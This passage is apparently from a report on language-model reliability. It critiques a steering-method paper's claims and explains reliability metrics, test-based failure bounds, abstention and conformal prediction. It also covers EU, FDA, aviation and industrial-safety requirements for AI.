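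### Faster than other methods, slower than the bare model

According to the abstract, the method reduces training and inference latency by 25–30%. The inference figure compares it with JAM and RSA-Control, two of the five rival methods. The method is still slower than the bare model, adding 1.8 milliseconds for one attribute, 3.4 for two and 5.1 for three. A reply takes 110 milliseconds in total, so controlling one attribute adds less than 2%. This is believable, because replacing a few hundred numbers takes very little computation, and it would be a good result for a control method.

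The training figure doesn't match the paper's table. With the method, one pass through the training data took 61 minutes, compared with 55 for ordinary fine-tuning and 72 for JAM, the slowest rival. The method was 11% slower than fine-tuning and 15% faster than JAM. The abstract attributes the savings to the sparse masks, but the table row that should show results without them is blank. The text reports only that removing them raised latency by about 20%.

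The 72 minutes for JAM are also puzzling, because *JAM* (Hunag, Chen and Umrawal, 2025) trains only a simple linear classifier on the model's activations, leaves the model unchanged, and describes the training time as negligible. JAM adds more time when it is used. It generates a reply, checks it with the classifier and, if the attribute is missing, shifts the activations and generates again. In the paper's measurements on Llama 3 8B, the two passes took 1.22 and 1.03 seconds, while the bare model needed 1.22 seconds in total. A method that took 30% less time than both passes together would need 1.58 seconds and still be slower than the bare model.

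### Whether the rivals are the methods described

Qiu and colleagues describe a rival called "Magicdec" that controls attributes by training on counterfactual examples, and they report that it produced the requested style 85.0% of the time. The paper they cite for it, *MagicDec* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is about something else. It speeds up generation from long prompts by letting a cheap draft version of the model, which reads only part of the key-value cache, propose several tokens for the full model to check in one pass. If the full model accepts each proposed token with probability 0.8 and the draft proposes three, each check yields

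(1 − 0.8⁴) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.95 tokens

on average. This made Llama 3.1 8B up to 2.51 times faster without lowering the quality of its output. MagicDec improves efficiency, but it has no means of making a sentence more formal.

The description fits the MAGIC method much better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed it for attributes that tend to occur together in training data, such as world news and negative sentiment (*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*). Qiu and colleagues probably confused the two names. If so, the 85.0% may be a fair result for MAGIC, but readers can't tell which program produced it.

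Qiu and colleagues also misdescribe Ctrl-G, another rival, as relying on learned control codes and needing extensive labelled data. Ctrl-G, introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), instead trains a small statistical model on text that the language model generates. This model estimates how likely each next token is to lead to a text that satisfies a formal rule, such as one requiring a certain phrase. Ctrl-G therefore looks further ahead than ordinary constrained decoding, and it met every constraint in a keyword test. Formality isn't a rule of this kind, and Qiu and colleagues don't explain how they turned it into one, so their score of 84.7% for Ctrl-G is hard to interpret.

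They correctly describe *RSA-Control* (Wang and Demberg, 2024) as needing no training. It raises the probability of tokens that would help an imagined listener recognise the desired attribute. This requires extra model runs under different prompts, which could explain why it is slower. Their description of the fifth rival, *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024), is roughly right, but that method runs its classifiers on sample texts before the final generation, not during it.

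### Control is not explanation

The evidence for interpretability is a "causal attribution score" of 0.83 for style and 0.85 for sentiment. Qiu and colleagues calculate it by changing one attribute setting and measuring whether the output changes as intended, but they give no formula. The printed table assigns these scores to JAM and has no row for the new method, probably because the labels were shifted by a row. In a separate test with 100 pairs of outputs per task, human judges agreed 87–88% of the time that only the intended attribute had changed.

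Both tests measure control. A high score would show that the "formal" setting makes a hospital summary formal, but it wouldn't help a doctor find out why the summary left out an allergy.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes using a steering vector to control a model from using it to explain how the model represents a concept. Control only requires that the vector reliably change behaviour, while the explanation requires evidence that the model uses the same variable in its own computation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why behaviour alone can't provide that evidence. If a token's score is the sum of two activations, adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) to them raises the score by 2 each time, so the result doesn't show which change resembles the model's normal computation. In real models,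 infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects.

A direction that detects a concept well may not be a good one for steering the model toward it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found that some such directions consistently suppress the concept when added to the activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) offers a better test, which compares the steering vector with the activation the model itself produces for the target and examines what later layers can do with the edited activation.

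Qiu and colleagues come closest to testing their causal theory when they remove the structural causal model, which lowers style consistency from 92.3% to 80.5%. But the version without it also feeds the attribute into the decoder's input instead of editing the activations, so consistency could have dropped just because activations are a better place to intervene.

### What a joint claim has to show

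To show that one method improves control, interpretability and efficiency, researchers should compare it with the same baseline on all three. The obvious choice is the unmodified model with a good prompt. If the baselines differ, a method can seem to improve everything because its speed was compared with that of a slow method and its control with that of a weak one. The test texts should also resemble those in the intended use in length and subject, and the results should count the errors that would cause harm there.

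Interpretability needs a measure on which a method can't score well just by controlling the model well. *LIBERTy* (2026) offers one for explanations that name the concepts behind a model's decision. It starts with a causal graph of at least eight concepts and generates a text from their values. It then changes one concept, works out the effects on the others and generates the text again. Researchers can compare the effect an explanation implies for that concept with the change in the model's decision. The generated texts don't read like authentic human writing, so researchers would still need to check a good score on real records.

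JAM, which Huang and colleagues also present as more controllable, interpretable and efficient, does only partly better by these standards. They did compare it with prompting. In GPT-4's honesty comparisons on Llama 3 8B, JAM won 50% of the time and prompting 24%, but the two methods tied on Mistral 7B. The causal analysis is weaker. It shifts activations until one classifier's output changes, for example on honesty, and then checks whether another's does too. The model generates no text after the shift, so the analysis shows how the classifiers are related, not how one attribute affects another in the model's writing.

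Desai and colleagues combine activation readings and steering in one system. They say it runs at native inference speed, but they measured its speedup against a slow inspection tool, not the bare model.

The evidence for Steerling-8B is much better, because Guide Labs measured interpretability separately from control and efficiency. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that interpretability measures, such as how accurately the model predicts concepts, improved with more training compute. Guide Labs also expects the concept module's share of the weights to fall below 1% in the largest models. But the module modestly reduces performance and the steering results were weak, so the method improves interpretability without improving all three goals.

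The best-supported joint gain is even narrower. Anthropic's probe cascade catches jailbreaks using much less compute, without weakening detection, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote a particular reply.

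## How much evidence of reliability can testing supply?

Anthropic's paid testers made 198,000 attempts on that cascade, far more than most operators could afford, and found one serious failure. A test of affordable size can show that a system fails less than about once in a thousand or ten thousand requests, as long as the system and the kinds of request stay the same. It can't establish the much lower failure rates that engineers demand of life-critical software.

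### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose two maintenance assistants each answer 80% of questions correctly. One always gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right, so a technician can learn which topics to avoid. The other has an 80% chance of being right each time it answers any question, so its chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy, using four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

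| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether faults or rewording lower accuracy | Accuracy after the change ÷ original accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the result | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
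| Safety | How often and how badly the system breaks rules | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × their average severity |

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 for consistency, as does one that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The predictability penalty is the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so an agent that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 on that task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

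### What the 2026 measurements show

The study covered 15 models and ran each task five times. GAIA contains 165 open-ended tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, as used here, simulates airline customer service. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 give the scores by test.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
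|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Between the two Gemini models, accuracy on GAIA rose by 32 percentage points and consistency by only 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to strong models, because a weak model that always fails a task is scored as consistent on it. Tool faults had little effect on most models, but rewording the instructions made some perform noticeably worse. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23%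 of questions.

A stronger model can be much more consistent even when it can solve only slightly more cases. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times on fault-diagnosis tasks. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so most of the gain was in reliability.

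Newer models still make occasional mistakes on very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get every repeated run and every variant of a task right. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), scored 92.4%. At least one of five earlier models had failed each of the original prompts, so these scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

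Results for agents are worse. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs. Toloka sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of it. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) describes a test of 12 models. GPT-6 Astra came first, the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten, and 15.7% of 53,100 runs included a safety failure.

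A pass or fail mark can also hide differences that matter to a patient. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models, compressed to 4 bits, on 50 clinical tasks five times each with identical inputs. With random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders varied between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the orders differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to test for. In 22, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing mark, although the agent's actions differed materially. The benchmark also returns a success message to the agent for every readable order, even one that the hospital's record server would reject. A hospital should therefore compare the orders themselves across runs.

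### Why the same prompt can give different replies

At a temperature of zero, the sampling rule always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply, but on a busy server it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A model's activations are sums of thousands of products, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is ranked first. The rest of the reply may then differ too.

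In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the lab's conclusion that varying load is the main cause on nearly all services. Many people had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish.

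Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs with ordinary software, and a 100% match with the batch-invariant version. The fixed order isn't the fastest for every batch, and Morph puts the overhead at about 34%. If each token took 34% longer, a speed of 100 tokens a second would fall to about 75.

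An operator with its own hardware may avoid this. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their own server reproduced its output exactly at temperature zero. The batch also does not vary on a tablet that handles one request at a time.

When a model's output is reproducible, an investigator can replay a failure, but the model can still give the same wrong answer every time. Repeating an identical prompt adds no evidence of reliability because the output doesn't change, so a test needs different cases.

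### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of requests, independently each time. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate therefore takes 30,000 trials without a failure. At 17.6 cents a summary, running the hospital summariser that many times would cost $5,280. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare each summary with the record, checking them all would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

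A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the hospital would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. The system's true failure rate also has to be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the hospital allows, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

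### What weakens the bound

The formula assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects whenever they report none. If the doctors notice only 80% of bad summaries, 30,000 summaries with no reported failures support an upper bound of 1 in 8,000 on the failure rate.

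The test itself may be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three ways agents could have found GAIA's answers during the tests, including from copies on public websites. The team has since closed off these routes. Such faults support the call by Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, for better tools to measure AI safety.

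Trials that resemble each other also carry less information than their number suggests. If the test has m cases from each patient and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same patient's cases, a rough correction is

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 30,000 summaries come from 300 patients, 100 each, and summaries from the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 2,750 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate then weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

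The bound applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose the summariser fails on 5% of records from newborns and almost never on others. If newborns make up 1% of patients, it fails once in 2,000 summaries. If the hospital opens a maternity ward and their share rises to 20%, the same model will fail once in 100. Larger changes can cause far more failures. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that systems scoring above 90 on the examples they could see averaged 9.9 on unseen tests, partly because their solutions had adapted to the examples.

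Updating the model, changing its prompt or compressing it undermines the evidence in a similar way, even when the change is a repair. If the hospital finds an error on trial 20,000 and rewrites the prompt to fix it, the earlier trials tested a different system, so strictly the count has to start again. Rerunning the old cases will show whether the repair broke any of them, but the hospital needs fresh cases for a new bound because it chose the repair to suit the old ones.

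### Butler and Finelli's argument

Life-critical software has to meet much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

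Repairing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to below 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Engineers also can't just run two programs and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a summariser and a second model that checks it each miss 1% of allergies. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 allergy in 10,000. If the second model overlooks half of the allergies the first one missed, both miss 1 in 200. Two models trained on similar text could easily share errors like this. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't confirm independence at extremely low failure rates, because that would take the same impractical amount of testing.

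An operator can test thousands of copies of a language model at once, which is an advantage over flight hardware. Butler and Finelli allow that slow systems can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.3 years of testing. But they add that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. For a model that makes one decision an hour and may fail at most once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion trials without a failure. At 17.6 cents each, the trials would cost $528 million. If checking each answer took five minutes, the work would occupy 125,000 people for a year. Automatic grading could remove most of this labour, but the grader would itself have to be extremely reliable.

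The argument concerns extreme failure rates, but testing is still useful for weaker claims. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. If a doctor reads every summary, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on missed allergies may be useful.

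### Letting the model decline

An operator can also lower the failure rate through abstention, in which the model or a separate checker withholds uncertain answers and passes those questions to a person. Suppose an assistant would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If it declines 150, including 60 it would have got wrong, 40 errors remain in 850 answers, and the error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%. Declining 150 questions at random would leave the rate at 10%.

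The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. On GAIA, declining the low-confidence tasks made most models somewhat more accurate. On the airline tasks, it helped most models no more than declining tasks at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A model's stated confidence can match its average success rate without indicating which tasks it will fail. Across pairs of one success and one failure, Gemini 3.5 Flash was more confident about the success only 54% of the time.

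### Many samples or one probe

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times. The software groups the answers by meaning, so that "45 Nm" and "45 newton metres" count as one, and computes

H = −sum of (share of each group × log₂ of that share).

If all ten answers agree, the entropy H is 0. If seven mean 45 and three mean 54, H is 0.88 bits, and the assistant could refer the technician to the manual. The method doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it works with a commercial model as long as the provider allows random sampling.

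The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model misreads the torque table the same way ten times, H is 0 even though the answer is wrong. The method also requires more output. Ten 200-token answers from Claude Fable 5.2 cost 8 cents instead of 0.8 cents for one, not counting the prompt or grouping the answers. On the tablet, generating ten answers one after another would take 80 seconds. Generating them as one batch could take little longer than a single answer, but would use more energy.

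A probe can estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single reply. During training, the developer samples many answers and teaches the probe to predict the resulting H. Like other probes, it then adds almost no computation when used. "Semantic Entropy Probes" (2024) found that these probes didn't fully match the accuracy of sampling, but held up better on new kinds of question than probes trained directly to predict correctness. Because the probe learns from semantic entropy, it will tend to miss the same consistent mistakes. It suits the tablet well, and an operator with more time could sample several answers only when the probe's reading is borderline.

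### What conformal prediction guarantees

None of these scores shows how often an answer above a given threshold will be wrong. Conformal prediction turns a score into a guarantee by returning a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It needs n past cases with known answers.

1. Score how badly the correct answer fits the model's output in each past case, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it.
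2. Sort the scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new case, return every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 999 past cases and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. The set then contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time, even with a poor model, though a poor model produces larger sets. The assistant could answer when the set contains one torque value and decline when it contains several.

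The guarantee assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A new ward or a changed model can break that assumption, just as it weakens the rule of three. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the rate could be 98.9% for the nine-tenths of patients with common conditions and only 60% for the rest. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the one-answer sets by themselves, so more than 5% of the answers that the assistant gives could be wrong.

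Very low error rates again require many cases. For α = 1 in 10,000, the operator needs at least 9,999 past cases. With fewer, the threshold would be higher than any observed score, and the set would have to include every candidate. Free text is also difficult because nobody can list every possible summary.

### Where testing runs out

Formal verification proves that a program has a property for every permitted input, so it doesn't rely on counting test cases. It works well for small programs around the model, such as a grammar engine, a permission check or a filter on temperature settings.

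Proving things about the model itself is much harder. One approach is to follow the range of possible values through each layer, but the ranges soon become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, yet a method that treats the two terms separately can only bound the result between −1 and 1. Over 32 layers, such errors can grow until the bound is useless. An exact proof may require checking every combination of neurons that are on or off, and 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

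The other obstacle is specifying what to prove, and faster proof-writing would not remove it. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, so AI may well make proofs about software easier to produce. But mathematicians could state that problem exactly, while nobody has a formal definition of a summary that leaves out nothing important.

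A proof about a small program can still strengthen a modest test of the model. Suppose tests show that a model proposes a dangerous heater setting at most once in 1,000 requests, and engineers put the chance that their range check contains any fault at 1 in 1,000. Even if a faulty check let every dangerous setting through, the chance of one reaching the heater would be about 1 in a million per request. Unlike multiplying the error rates of two models, this calculation doesn't assume that the model and the check fail on different inputs. It depends on the engineers' judgement about the check, and it covers only errors that the check can detect, so a torque value that is wrong but within the normal range would pass.

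Interpretability can help an operator decide what to test. For example, Gao and colleagues traced a bracket-counting circuit and used it to correctly predict errors on very long lists, which a random sample of ordinary code might not have included. If a hospital learned in the same way that its summariser loses track of allergies in long records, it could test long records heavily or send them to a person. The hospital would still not have a failure rate, because researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that the same problem affects ordinary software, because a model of a program's internal structure rests on assumptions that take an impractical amount of testing to confirm.

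## What do regulators in medicine, aviation, industry and finance require?

Neither testing a language model nor knowing its internal workings can show that it almost never fails, so regulators have to choose what other evidence to accept. Most want limits on what the model may do and a person who can check its output or stop the model. They say little about efficiency, and none of their main documents requires anyone to explain a model's internal computation.

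As of December 2026, few of these rules are binding. EU law sets detailed duties for high-risk AI, but they won't apply until December 2027. The European aviation rules are still proposals, and the main US documents on medicine, industry and banking are guidance that organisations don't have to follow.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is a binding law from 2024 that covers all sectors. It places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and some on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The table gives the four duties most relevant here, as the 2024 text states them.

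| Duty | What the provider has to do | Main goal |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life | Interpretability, mostly after an error |
| Information (Article 13) | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and state its accuracy and limits in the instructions | Interpretability |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it | Controllability |
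| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level of both and maintain it | Controllability |

The Act sets no error rate, and these articles don't mention a model's activations. Technical standards are supposed to settle details such as whether linking each sentence of a summary to its source note makes the summary transparent enough.

Text logs take up little storage. The hospital summariser reads 20,000 tokens and writes 400, which is about 80 kilobytes of English. Also saving one list of activations per layer for each token would take about 5.3 gigabytes per summary on a model the size of Llama 3 8B. A hospital will therefore log only the text, the model version and the settings, and an investigator who wants the activations will have to run the model again. That works only if the hospital can still get the same model, and a commercial provider may have withdrawn it.

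The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, compliance was harder than expected because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

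The amendments also narrow the class of high-risk systems. AI that acts as a safety component of a regulated product can count as high-risk, but the new regulation defines a safety component as one whose purpose, as declared by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance doesn't qualify, even inside a regulated machine.

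The turbine technician's assistant would probably be exempt from the duties on this ground because its developer would describe it as a reference tool, even though a wrong torque value could wreck the turbine. The narrower definition spares many harmless products a heavy burden, but it classifies a system by the provider's intended use rather than by the consequences of an error.

### Medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Since a change in the law in 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions has not been a device if it meets four conditions. It must:

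1. not process medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
2. work with medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines;
3. support the professional's decision without directing it; and
4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The conditions are binding law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final but non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets them. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current text, which FDA issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January.

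The fourth condition comes closer to requiring interpretability than anything else in US medical software law, but it concerns evidence rather than the model's internal workings. FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and inputs, describe in plain language how they built it, and report the data and clinical studies behind it. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. A summary of the general approach is enough, and FDA lists machine learning as one possible approach, so a developer could meet these recommendations with a model whose internal steps nobody can trace.

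FDA names patient summaries among the functions that can meet the conditions, so the hospital summariser has a good chance of staying outside device regulation. Linking each sentence to its source note would help a doctor review the basis for what the summary says. But FDA also expects the inputs behind a recommendation to include all material information, and a doctor who follows every link will still not see an allergy that the summary left out. The hospital could have ordinary software copy the allergy list from the record into every summary.

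Whether FDA regulates software as a medical device can depend on how urgent the decision is. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may escape device rules, but FDA would regulate software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, and both are more likely when they have no time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has still not defined "time-critical", so an emergency department can't tell from the guidance whether a decision that a doctor must make in ten minutes qualifies.

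The guidance is more flexible about software that offers only one recommendation. FDA says it won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps developers of language models, which usually give one answer unless asked for several, but someone still has to establish that only one option was appropriate.

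FDA has said much less about generative models. According to Covington, the guidance does not address AI or tools for patients. In November 2024, an FDA advisory committee discussed devices that use generative models, but the discussion created no rules. A generative model that fails any of the four conditions, or that advises patients directly, is a device like any other, and FDA can ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. Such evidence is hard to produce for free text because a chatbot can give a practically unlimited number of replies, whereas a device that classifies a scan as normal or abnormal has only two outputs to validate.

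US medical rules thus exempt software from device regulation only if a doctor can review the basis for its output. They leave the method of control, the cost and the choice of model to the developer. A current language model could probably meet the conditions for exemption when it writes summaries that a doctor reads without urgency. Getting one through device review for emergency decisions would be much harder.

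### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published two non-binding sets of proposals, which it described in a paper presented to a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, formally proposes detailed specifications. *Concept Paper – Proposed Issue 03*, published on 3 June 2026, is a draft of the agency's guidance.

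The AI Act applies to most of aviation indirectly, through aviation law. On its page for the formal proposal, EASA presents the specifications as a response to the section of the Act that contains the duties in the table above. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the specifications are generic and that EASA planned a further proposal for 2026 to write them into the rules for each field of aviation.

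EASA sorts AI into levels by how much people depend on it. At level 0, the AI processes information with no link to decisions. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention in real time. A maintenance assistant that answers a mechanic's questions would be level 1.

The proposals seem to cover language models. mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*, a personal essay on the guidance, reports that EASA explicitly includes generative language models in its scope. EASA itself listed them, alongside reinforcement learning, as an emerging technology for discussion at a conference in September 2026. At an earlier event, according to EASA, the Lufthansa Group described its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, which is still some way from having an approved system in daily use.

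EASA suggests that authorities ask how a developer selected, labelled and protected the training data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use. An airline that rents a commercial model can't answer, because providers keep most of this information secret and don't train the model for a particular use. EASA also suggests asking for evidence that covers abnormal and extreme conditions. An airline could test for some of these, but the range of questions a mechanic might type is much wider than the range of inputs to a fuel gauge.

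Approved organisations have a more realistic route for tools they use in their own work. EASA proposes that a tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related task without such a check, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk.

Suppose the assistant gives a mechanic a torque value and the manual page it comes from. The mechanic is relying on the model unless he or she opens the manual and reads the value there before tightening the bolt. If the assistant finds the page in eight seconds and checking it takes a minute, the mechanic still saves nearly four minutes compared with a five-minute search by hand. The airline would have to make sure that mechanics do open the manual. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks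 for a workable role with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

For interpretability, EASA asks only that an explanation suit the safety and operational context. A pilot with seconds to react would need a quite different explanation from an investigator with months. Under its proposals, efficiency is left to the operator, but AI must not lower the level of safety. A current language model could meet these expectations as a search tool whose answers a qualified person checks, but not as a system that acts on its own in flight.

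### Industry

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in it, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guidance is voluntary, but it contains the bluntest statement in any of these documents, that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology because they can fabricate plausible falsehoods.

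The agencies say that industry typically uses predictive models close to the equipment and language models in the business systems above it, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The predictive models estimate such things as when a bearing will wear out. The agencies recommend that plants push data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection inwards, which an attacker could use.

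They advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component, define safe limits, and return to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI falls below a set standard. Operators should also limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, partly because a fault can spread before anyone notices it. Contracts should let the operator switch AI features off. Staff should practise checking the AI's output by other means, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses, so that they keep the skills they would need if it failed.

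The agencies also want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a plant checks 100 generators every day and four fail in a year. A false-alarm rate of 1% would then mean about 365 false alarms, or roughly 90 for every real failure, and operators would soon start to ignore the alarms.

The agencies say that transparency is critical for safety and compliance, and that opaque models make faults slower to diagnose and correct. They encourage operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for operational technology. They give efficiency more attention than regulators in the other sectors do, because an AI system may be too slow for the strict timing that some processes need.

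Functional-safety standards explain why the agencies want language models kept away from safety decisions. The main one, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four levels. For a function that operates continuously, the least demanding level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the strictest requires fewer than one per 100 million. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets even the least demanding level would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on a single system. Engineers normally support a claim that a system meets a level with evidence about how they designed and checked each part, and nobody can supply that evidence for billions of learned weights.

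Standards bodies have started to address AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI by how directly it affects a safety function and by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it. The report describes options but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC then began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that would set requirements. The joint guidance warns that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure demands.

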